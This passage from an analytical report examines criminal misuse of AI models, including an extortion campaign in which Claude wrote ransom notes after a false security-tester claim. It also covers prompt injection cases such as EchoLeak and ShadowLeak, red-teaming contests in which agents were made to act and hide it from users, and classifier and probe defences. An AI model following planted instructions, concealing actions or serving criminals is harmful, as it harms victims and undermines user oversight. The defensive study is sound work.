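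This operator threatened to publish victims' files, rather than encrypting them and selling back the key as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited each organisation's figures and its industry's regulations. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic gives the range of demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but also writes that they occasionally exceeded $500,000. It reports no payments, so its account doesn't show what the campaign earned.

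Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person could now do work that might once have taken a team. A criminal working alone also has no accomplices to pay. Anthropic's investigators found the operation through ad hoc searches for abuse, after the break-ins had begun. They banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and started building a classifier for similar activity.

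### Cheaper crime

Other criminals used Claude to do work they lacked the skills for. Anthropic describes a seller in the UK who offered ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have written the encryption without Claude. It also found North Korean workers using false identities to get and keep remote programming jobs at foreign companies. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with active employment, such as asking it to explain code, fix errors and polish messages to colleagues. The FBI estimates that the wider scheme, which predates these models, brings North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

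By 2026, some criminals were using AI for most of an intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. One French-speaking operator automatically downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that programmers had left in the code. The affiliates also stole victims' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, presumably at its owner's expense. After breaching a software provider, one affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another break-in, bulk theft began within hours of first access.

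The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums these up as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones." That fits the ShinyHunters cases, since criminals were stealing and ransoming data long before language models existed. A case from May 2026 is closer to a new kind of attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that Google believes a criminal developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it widely. Google alerted the maker and may have prevented the attack.

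Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, and doesn't name another. The criminals may have used an open-weight model with no safeguards left to bypass.

### When a bypass pays

A simple inequality helps to compare these schemes. An attack on a safeguard pays when

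N × s × v > F + N × c + L

N is the number of times the attacker uses the bypass, s is the share of uses that succeed, and v is the extra value of each success. F is the cost of finding or buying the bypass, and c is the cost of each query. L is the expected loss from bans and prosecution, meaning each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Because v is the capability gain described earlier, expressed in money, the attacker has to measure it against the best alternative tool. If a fraudulent email earns $10 but a free downloadable model would write one just as good, v is zero, and it makes no sense to spend anything on jailbreaking a hosted model to write it.

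Rearranging the inequality gives the number of uses an attacker needs to break even:

N > (F + L) ÷ (s × v − c)

This holds only when s × v is larger than c. Otherwise the average use costs at least as much as it brings in, and more uses can't produce a profit.

The figures below are invented. One attacker has a jailbreak that works on a single request, and the other has a universal jailbreak that took ten times as much effort to find.

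| | One-off jailbreak | Reusable jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 1 | 1,000 |
| Success rate (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Extra value per success (v) | $40 | $40 |
| **Expected gain** | **$20** | **$20,000** |
| Finding the bypass (F) | $500 | $5,000 |
| Queries, at $1 each (N × c) | $1 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss from bans and prosecution (L) | $50 | $2,000 |
| **Profit or loss** | **−$531** | **+$12,000** |

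The owner of the reusable jailbreak breaks even at the 369th use. Storm-2139's providers could reach a similar number of uses by selling the same tools to many customers. They also paid almost nothing for queries because they used stolen accounts, whose owners were left to deal with the bill and any suspension.

Each defence affects a different part of the inequality. The next table shows how changing one invented number at a time would alter the reusable jailbreak's $12,000 profit.

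| Change | Term | Before | After | New profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better refusal training or a better classifier | s | 50% | 10% | −$4,000 |
| Several safeguards that fail on different inputs, so the search takes longer | F | $5,000 | $20,000 | −$3,000 |
| Monitoring that leads to an earlier ban or repair | N | 1,000 | 200 | −$3,200 |
| Identity checks that make accounts more expensive | c | $1 | $10 | +$3,000 |
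| Lawsuits and prosecution | L | $2,000 | $15,000 | −$1,000 |
| A better free alternative | v | $40 | $5 | −$5,500 |

The table doesn't rank the defences, because the size of each change is arbitrary. One measure usually changes several terms. A classifier that blocks more attempts lowers s, and it also raises L because the provider has more blocked attempts to notice. Microsoft's lawsuit raised L, and the seizure of the website also reduced N. No developer can control the change in the last row, since another company may release a capable open-weight model at any time.

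Poison Claude's profit depended on cheap accounts, not on a jailbreak, so better refusal training wouldn't have affected it. Adding a few dollars to the cost of each registration might have ruined it. Okta recommends requiring passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a device, and reports that it has not seen them in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. Okta sells this technology, but its advice makes sense because passkeys would make each fraudulent account more expensive to create. Anthropic began checking government identity documents for some new accounts in April 2026. Customers can protect themselves by capping the spending on each API key, which limits how much a thief can use a stolen one.

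Extortion is different because a single successful jailbreak can be worth so much. The one-off jailbreak in the example costs $551 and works half the time, so it pays once the extra value of a success exceeds $1,102. If a model's help raises the chance of collecting a $75,000 ransom by two percentage points, that help is worth $1,500 on average, which is enough to justify a jailbreak that works only once. Quick repairs can therefore ruin a reseller, who needs hundreds of uses, but still come too late to stop an extortionist, who may need only one.

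A cover story can make even a small crime profitable. If the attacker invents one in a few minutes, F might fall from $500 to $5. L might also fall to $5 if the attacker has invested little in the account. At even odds of success, the single $40 task then has an expected gain of $20 against costs of $11.

### How often criminals needed a jailbreak

Of the six schemes described above that involve a known hosted model, only Storm-2139 clearly relied on tools built to get past safeguards, and it also needed stolen accounts. A ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key, so the key's owner paid for the queries, but that doesn't explain why Claude complied. Poison Claude relied on promotional credit. The 2025 extortionist falsely claimed to be a security tester. The North Korean workers mostly made requests that a model should grant to any programmer, so Claude complied. Anthropic doesn't explain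 how the ransomware seller got Claude's help.

The extortionist's lie counts as a jailbreak in the broad sense, but it required no technical discovery. Google describes a related approach by hackers linked to China, who told Gemini to act as a security expert and made up a scenario to justify their questions. It also reports that, as of early 2026, attackers had made no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of frontier models. Google has an interest in saying so and can report only what it has detected, but the claim fits the other cases.

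Six cases are too few to establish a rate, especially since companies tend to publish unusual ones. Anthropic warns that the cases in its 2026 report aren't typical of misuse. Skilled jailbreaks may also be underrepresented, because they might never be detected if used sparingly, whereas a stolen key eventually produces an unusual bill.

Still, the cases suggest that criminals seldom need a technical bypass for work that has an innocent version, such as programming or network testing, because a plausible cover story often works. Sexual images of real people are harder to justify, and in that case somebody built a bypass and found customers for it. Better safeguards could make more crimes depend on jailbreaks by making cover stories less effective. In its 2026 report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter protections against such use.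 Those protections may have deterred criminals, but the older models may also have been good enough for them, or Anthropic may have missed some of the abuse.

### What outsiders can check

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

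Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours more active or careless users. Claude graded the users' technical skill, one component of the risk score. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They treated each account as one actor, although a criminal can open several accounts and a reseller can serve many customers through one. They classified what users did with Claude's help but not how users got it to comply, so the study can't show how common jailbreaks are.

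Only Anthropic has the conversations behind these figures. The telecommunications company Verizon included some of the results in its annual data breach report but did not independently confirm them. Other evidence is easier to check. The Storm-2139 case has a court file, other researchers could search the data that Okta found on Telegram, and the ransomware seller advertised on criminal forums from January 2025.

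The extortion case is much harder to verify. Anthropic doesn't name the victims, and the instructions and ransom notes it published are simulated examples, so an outsider can't confirm that there were 17 victims or how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic benefits from appearing vigilant and from showing that its product lets one person do a team's work. But it had less reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards, which makes the basic account believable. Estimating how many organisations the same criminal could have robbed without Claude would require a comparison with similar criminals who used other tools, and Anthropic's records cover only people who used its own.

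## How attackers reached AI agents through the material they read, 2023–2026

Unlike the schemes described so far, prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to use an account, whether their own or someone else's. The attacker puts instructions in an email or web page and waits for another person's AI model to read them.

### One stream of text

A model receives its instructions and the material it reads in one sequence. The software around it builds this sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any email, web page or file that the model has fetched. Labels mark where each part begins, but they are in the sequence too, and the model has learned only from training how much weight to give them. If an email contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model has to work out that it came from a stranger and not from its user.

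Older software is vulnerable to a similar attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by having the program send its own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never have a fix as good as the one for SQL injection, and that defenders can at best make it less likely or less damaging (Help Net Security, *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, 2026).

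*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) showed that outsiders could control real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools, through text that the products retrieved. Most earlier work had assumed that the user was the attacker, but companies were starting to connect chatbots to search engines and email. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process a stranger's text to running a stranger's program.

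Tools and memory increase the damage these attacks can do. Greshake and colleagues warned that memory could carry an attacker's instructions into later conversations, and that an assistant able to read and send email could spread them to other people's assistants, as a computer worm does. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three things that a useful email assistant normally has together: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send information out.

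### What the attacker borrows

A deceived agent acts with its user's permissions, so it can open the files the user can open. Its actions may look like the user's own in the records. The attacker needs neither the user's password nor an account with the AI company.

Two of the safeguards described earlier work less well under these conditions. Refusal training helps little because an action like forwarding an email is wrong only because of who ordered it. Account-level monitoring finds little because the customer is the victim and may only have asked for a summary.

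A jailbreak's value depends on how much capability the attacker gains, whereas an injection's value depends on the victim's data or authority, so a better free model doesn't reduce it. The victim or the victim's employer also pays for the model's work. As an invented example, suppose an attack costs $5,000 to develop, the expected loss from prosecution is $2,000, and 10,000 emails cost $10 to send. If one email in 200 succeeds, the attacker has 50 victims and breaks even at about $140 from each. Greshake and colleagues expected such incentives to attract attackers, because injection takes less technical skill and money than most other attacks on machine learning.

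### Email, browsers and code

Email was an obvious route for attackers because anyone can email a stranger. In July 2025 a researcher showed that an email could make Google's Gemini add a false security alert to its summary of the message, with a phone number for fake technical support. IT Brew's *In summary* (2025) reports that the attack still worked five days after the demonstration was published, although in that trial Gemini also mentioned a hidden warning in the email. The attack needed no private data or tool for sending information out, because it relied on the victim calling the number.

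AI browsers read the pages their users visit, and some can act on those pages. In late 2025 Cato Networks, a security company, showed that several AI browsing assistants would follow instructions hidden in the web address of an otherwise legitimate page. In one demonstration, the instructions directed Perplexity's Comet to send the user's banking data to an attacker. According to *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL* (Hurley, 2025), Microsoft and Perplexity fixed the flaw, but Google had not when Cato published its findings. OpenAI had released its Atlas browser in October. A day later OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an emerging risk and said the long-term goal was an agent that users could trust as they would a security-aware colleague.

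Coding agents read comments, configuration files and proposed changes written by strangers, and many can run commands on the programmer's machine. A successful injection can therefore put a flaw into software that many other people will install. Programs that review code are targets too. In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs customers' small programs on its network, found that some of these programs contained text meant to sway the AI system that checks them for malicious code. Its report, *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors*, is first-hand evidence of real attackers using injection, whereas researchers staged the email and browser cases above. In July 2025 Google's spokesperson told IT Brew that he had not yet seen active attacks like the one on Gemini's summaries.

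### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. An attacker could exploit it by sending an email to an employee, who did not have to click on anything. When Copilot retrieved that email as background for its work, it followed the instructions inside, looked up other internal information and put it into a web request that the attacker could observe.

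The attack did not need to break Copilot's rules about which files each user could see, because the employee was entitled to the information and Copilot was acting on the employee's behalf. The people who found the attack objected that an email from an outsider without privileges should not be able to "relate to privileged data" at all, as quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. A permission system that checks only the user's identity can't enforce that, because it does not track whose text prompted the search.

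Microsoft took nearly five months to repair the flaw. It first tried to block each route the attack used, but this failed because there were too many and the model's behaviour was hard to predict. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that a fix was ready in April, but engineers found further weaknesses in May. Microsoft announced the completed repair in June. SecurityWeek reported that the company made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

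EchoLeak received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. It could have let an attacker take data, but according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a related attack on the same product from February 2024, in which Copilot put private information into a link that the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had found an attack that needed no click.

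Another case from 2025, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August, about two months after researchers reported it. There is no public evidence that it had victims either.

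### The 2025 competition

Single demonstrations can't show which models resist injection better. In March 2025 Gray Swan, an American AI security company, opened a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. The models worked as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, and in each one participants tried to make the agent break a rule. An agent acting as a medical clerk, for example, was not supposed to disclose another patient's records. Automated judges assessed the results, and the institute's staff reviewed appeals. Prizes totaled $171,800.

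Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. They got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) reported success rates per chat from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The contest included direct attacks, in which the participant played a dishonest user, and injections through material the agent read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are higher than 3.4% because they count sessions instead of individual attempts. The organisers assigned different scenarios to the two kinds of attack, so some of the gap may come from easier injection scenarios. Still, a gap this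 large suggests that developers had prepared their models better for direct attacks than for injections.

A model's capability only weakly predicted its resistance to attacks from the contest. The UK AI Security Institute compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but attackers succeeded against it slightly more often, in 2.58% of chats compared with 2.41%. The institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort developers put into defending them.

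### Hidden attacks

An injection does more damage if the user doesn't notice it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, in which attackers therefore usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant checking for urgent emails to mark one about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user could find this in the agent's log, but few users read long logs.

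The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used software tools through text, at 4.8%, compared with 2.5% against coding agents. Capability was again only weakly correlated with attack success. The correlation was −0.31, about as weak as in the earlier contest, and with so few models it could easily have been chance.

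Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on a model's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would often have to guess. But the rates also include the failed attempts made while developing a working attack, which lowers them. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A criminal who has found one working injection can send it to many people who use the same model in the same way, and would care more about this repeat success rate than about the 0.5%.

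Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 attacks in the selection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. NIST, the US standards agency, whose AI centre helped with the analysis, reports the same pattern. An attacker who beats a strong model may therefore need little extra work to beat weaker ones, which gives developers a reason to share what they learn. The organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models and gave the British and American government institutes all the attacks.

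### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Until late 2026, anyone choosing a model had to rely mainly on the developers' own figures, which were hard to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published prompt injection results for four kinds of agent and, for three of them, showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for one kind of agent, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

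On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 measures, including resistance to prompt injection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the injection score as the probability that at least one of 15 different attacks compromises the model. The last column below converts each score into a rate per attack, assuming for simplicity that all 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to work.

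| Model | Compromised within 15 attacks | Equivalent rate per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | 17.4% |

The Kimi figure comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, and open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Under the equal-chance assumption, a single attack was about 110 times as likely to work on Nvidia's model as on Google's best. The reported scores differ by a factor of only 41 because a score can't exceed 100%.

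Google's models became much more resistant to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. When the researchers reran the selected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. By December, Google had the two best scores on the tracker. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement exactly, but the improvement fits the institute's view that resistance depends on effort.

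A low score on the tracker doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. The score depends on how Gray Swan chose the 15 attacks and whether it adapted them to each model, details that iAfrica's report on the launch leaves out. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models in 147 simulated office scenarios that August, and every model failed in most of them. Their employer, Alice, sells AI security and so benefits from alarming results, but realistic office scenarios may also be harder than a general test.

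Gray Swan has commercial ties to AI laboratories. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the laboratories it serves, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did worst on injection, so the partnership evidently didn't lead to a flattering result.

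### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to put the developer's instructions first and the user's second, and to treat text from web pages or emails only as information. This addresses the problem at its source and adds no extra step for the user. Google also surrounds incoming material with reminders to keep to the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. But the model reads those reminders in the same stream of text as the attack, so they can persuade it to ignore the attack but can't guarantee that it will.

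The results above suggest that training can make successful injections much rarer, but they also show that an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safety document of February 2026 gives a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, without additional safeguards. As with the repeated jailbreaks described earlier, the rate rises more slowly than it would if every case were equally hard.

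Ranking instructions by source makes an agent less useful when the user wants it to follow what it reads. Someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the program's manual, and a manager may want it to do whatever a colleague's email requests. A model that treats all such text only as information will keep stopping to ask the user. If it makes exceptions for instructions that seem to fit the task, an attacker can write instructions that seem to fit too. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues designed their harmful actions to resemble the agent's real work.

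### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that scans incoming material for planted instructions or checks the agent's planned actions. A company can add one to a model it didn't train. In the February 2026 figures, additional safeguards reduced attackers' success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Detectors are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that such attacks have easily beaten defences that once reported an attack success rate of 0%. NIST advises testers to keep changing their attacks, since a system that blocks the known ones may have other weaknesses.

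False positives make detectors less useful for agents that read a lot. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. If its errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 documents per task would get at least one false alarm in about 39% of tasks. If one document in 10,000 contains an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks, it would raise more than 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. Users will soon learn to dismiss the alarms. If the system discards flagged documents instead, the agent may miss something important without the user knowing.

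### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The most dependable defences assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and they restrict what can happen next. Amazon took this approach with Q, its business assistant. Data could leak through links in the assistant's answers, so Amazon stopped displaying links. An injection could still deceive the model, but it could no longer leak data through links, because ordinary program code enforced the restriction whatever the model wrote.

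A more elaborate design separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and plans the steps. Another reads the untrusted material but has no tools and can return only a specified kind of answer, such as a date or a price. Surrounding code carries out the plan and rejects anything else. An email could still supply a false meeting date, but it couldn't add a step that sends the user's files to a stranger. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs because the same attack templates worked across several companies' models.

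This also stops the agent from doing some of the things people bought it for. The table applies Willison's three conditions to an email assistant.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| No private files in a session that includes a stranger's email | Theft of those files through that email | Replies that combine a new customer's question with internal records |
| No reading of strangers' emails | Injection through those emails | Summaries and sorting of mail from new contacts |
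| No outside messages or web requests without approval | Unnoticed sending of stolen data | Automatic replies and web searches |

These losses vary with the job. An assistant that sorts internal documents hardly needs outside contact, so cutting it off does little harm. A sales assistant that can't read strangers' emails is nearly useless. Separating planning from reading also rules out tasks in which the right next step depends on instructions in the document.

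Requiring a person to approve actions preserves more of the agent's abilities, but it takes time and works only if the person understands each request. Someone who has approved 40 harmless actions may not look closely at the next one. Limits on tools can't prevent every harm either, because an assistant that can't send messages can still mislead the person who reads its answer. The false alert in Gemini's summary required only permission to display text.

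### Injection against the attacker's agent

Criminals' own agents have the same weakness. Tracebit, a security company, planted short texts in decoy passwords on a simulated corporate network. The texts were meant to trigger the refusal training of any attacking agent that read them, making it stop. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full control of the account in 93% of runs without the texts and in none with them. Across five models, agents completed at least one of the possible attacks in 91% of runs without a planted text and 15% of runs with one.

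The method depends on refusal training, so it may fail against an open-weight model stripped of it. Tracebit had not yet tested such models, but its decoys also raised an ordinary alarm in every run, and that alarm doesn't depend on how the model reacts to the text.

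## How separate classifiers raised the cost of attack, 2025–2026

Filters like the ones that scan emails for planted instructions can also check a user's requests and the model's answers. Developers came to depend on them because refusal training kept failing on its own. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, including many of the most effective attacks then known. With only its refusal training as protection, the model blocked 14% of the attempts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training methods aren't robust enough to prevent misuse by themselves.

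A separate classifier has some advantages over further refusal training. Developers don't train it to be helpful, so it avoids the conflict between helpfulness and safety that Wei and colleagues described. They can also retrain or replace it without changing the main model. But a classifier may still fail on inputs unlike its training examples, which is the other weakness Wei and colleagues identified, mismatched generalisation.

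### Written rules and invented examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic tried to cover more of those inputs. The company starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. The rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry, but forbid help with buying or purifying restricted substances. The list of permitted content helps keep the classifier from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

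A language model without refusal training then writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and rephrase this material, restyle it to resemble known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. Anthropic adds ordinary requests written by contractors so that the classifier also learns to recognize harmless use. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

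Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers. One reads the user's input before the model responds. The other reads the output as the model writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Training the output classifier means minimising a quantity of this form:

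loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all positions of (error in guessing the finished answer's label)

The weight λ controls how much the classifier is still trained on ordinary text prediction, which stabilises training. The sum trains it to recognise a harmful answer from the opening words, before the dangerous part appears. In use, a single high estimate permanently stops the answer, so during training Anthropic gradually replaces the current estimate at each position with the highest one so far.

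### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them were active over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually cites "over 3,000" hours because of the interval's lower bound.

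The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though nine reached that level on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best results were also partly due to the scoring, which could give points to long, rambling answers of little use.

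Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Anthropic says it chose this goal because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without scientific training needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting what they needed at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting through all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation probably overstates the safeguard's strength, because an attacker can fill some gaps from books or other models, and a person who already has expertise may need help with only one step.

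The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. For the next version, Anthropic expanded the list of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller models as classifiers. With this version in place, 4.4% of the automated jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 86% without classifiers. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

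The bounty participants spent their 3,000 hours attacking only the strict prototype, so their results don't show how well the milder version resists attack. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

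### Reading both sides of a conversation

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for input and output. An attacker could split a harmful request into parts that looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the request. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on the GPQA science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, were not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two scores suggested that attackers could find versions that did less damage to the answers.

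Their successor system uses an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request that produced it. It needs about 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model reads the output. Cunningham and colleagues also developed two systems that need less compute, described below, and had people attack all four. In the table, a serious attack is one that got answers to at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

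| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious attacks found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in the last row is large and well supported. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious attacks on average, but chance alone would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the prize rules between tests. The time attackers needed is some evidence of a gain, since the only serious attack on the last system took 30 hours to find, longer than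 the quickest one on any of the others.

Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of requests that the classifiers flagged during a month of live traffic. The drop is about a third when measured against the older pair of classifiers in the table, which was retrained and tested in the same way as the others.

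No participant got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty measures only what its participants can do in the time they put in, and better-equipped attackers may do more.

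### A cheap check before a costly one

Both of the systems that use less compute are classifier cascades. Like Astra's two-tier system, they run a small check on all traffic and send some of it on to a more accurate check that uses more compute. The first check can raise many false alarms because flagging an exchange only sends it to the second. In the system with two classifiers, users would see a refusal only if the larger classifier also classified the exchange as harmful.

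Suppose a developer checks a million exchanges, at $3 per thousand with a large classifier or $1 per thousand with a small one. These prices are invented, but their ratio and the shares of exchanges passed on come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Arrangement | Cheap check | Costly check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier reads everything | None | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Small classifier passes on 10% | $1,000 | $300 | $1,300 |
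| Probe passes on 5.5% | Almost nothing | $165 | $165 |

In the middle row, the small classifier accounts for 77% of the total cost. Even if it passed nothing on, the total could not fall below $1,000, so further savings had to come from a cheaper way to screen everything. The probe cuts the total by a factor of about eight, which agrees with the saving Cunningham and colleagues measured. They also report a fortyfold saving, but that is relative to their original exchange classifier and includes gains from newer models and more efficient software.

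### Probes

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out what to write next. Normally it uses these numbers and discards them. A probe is a very small classifier that looks for signs of harm in them. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. A higher z means harm is more likely. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one pair of downloadable models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

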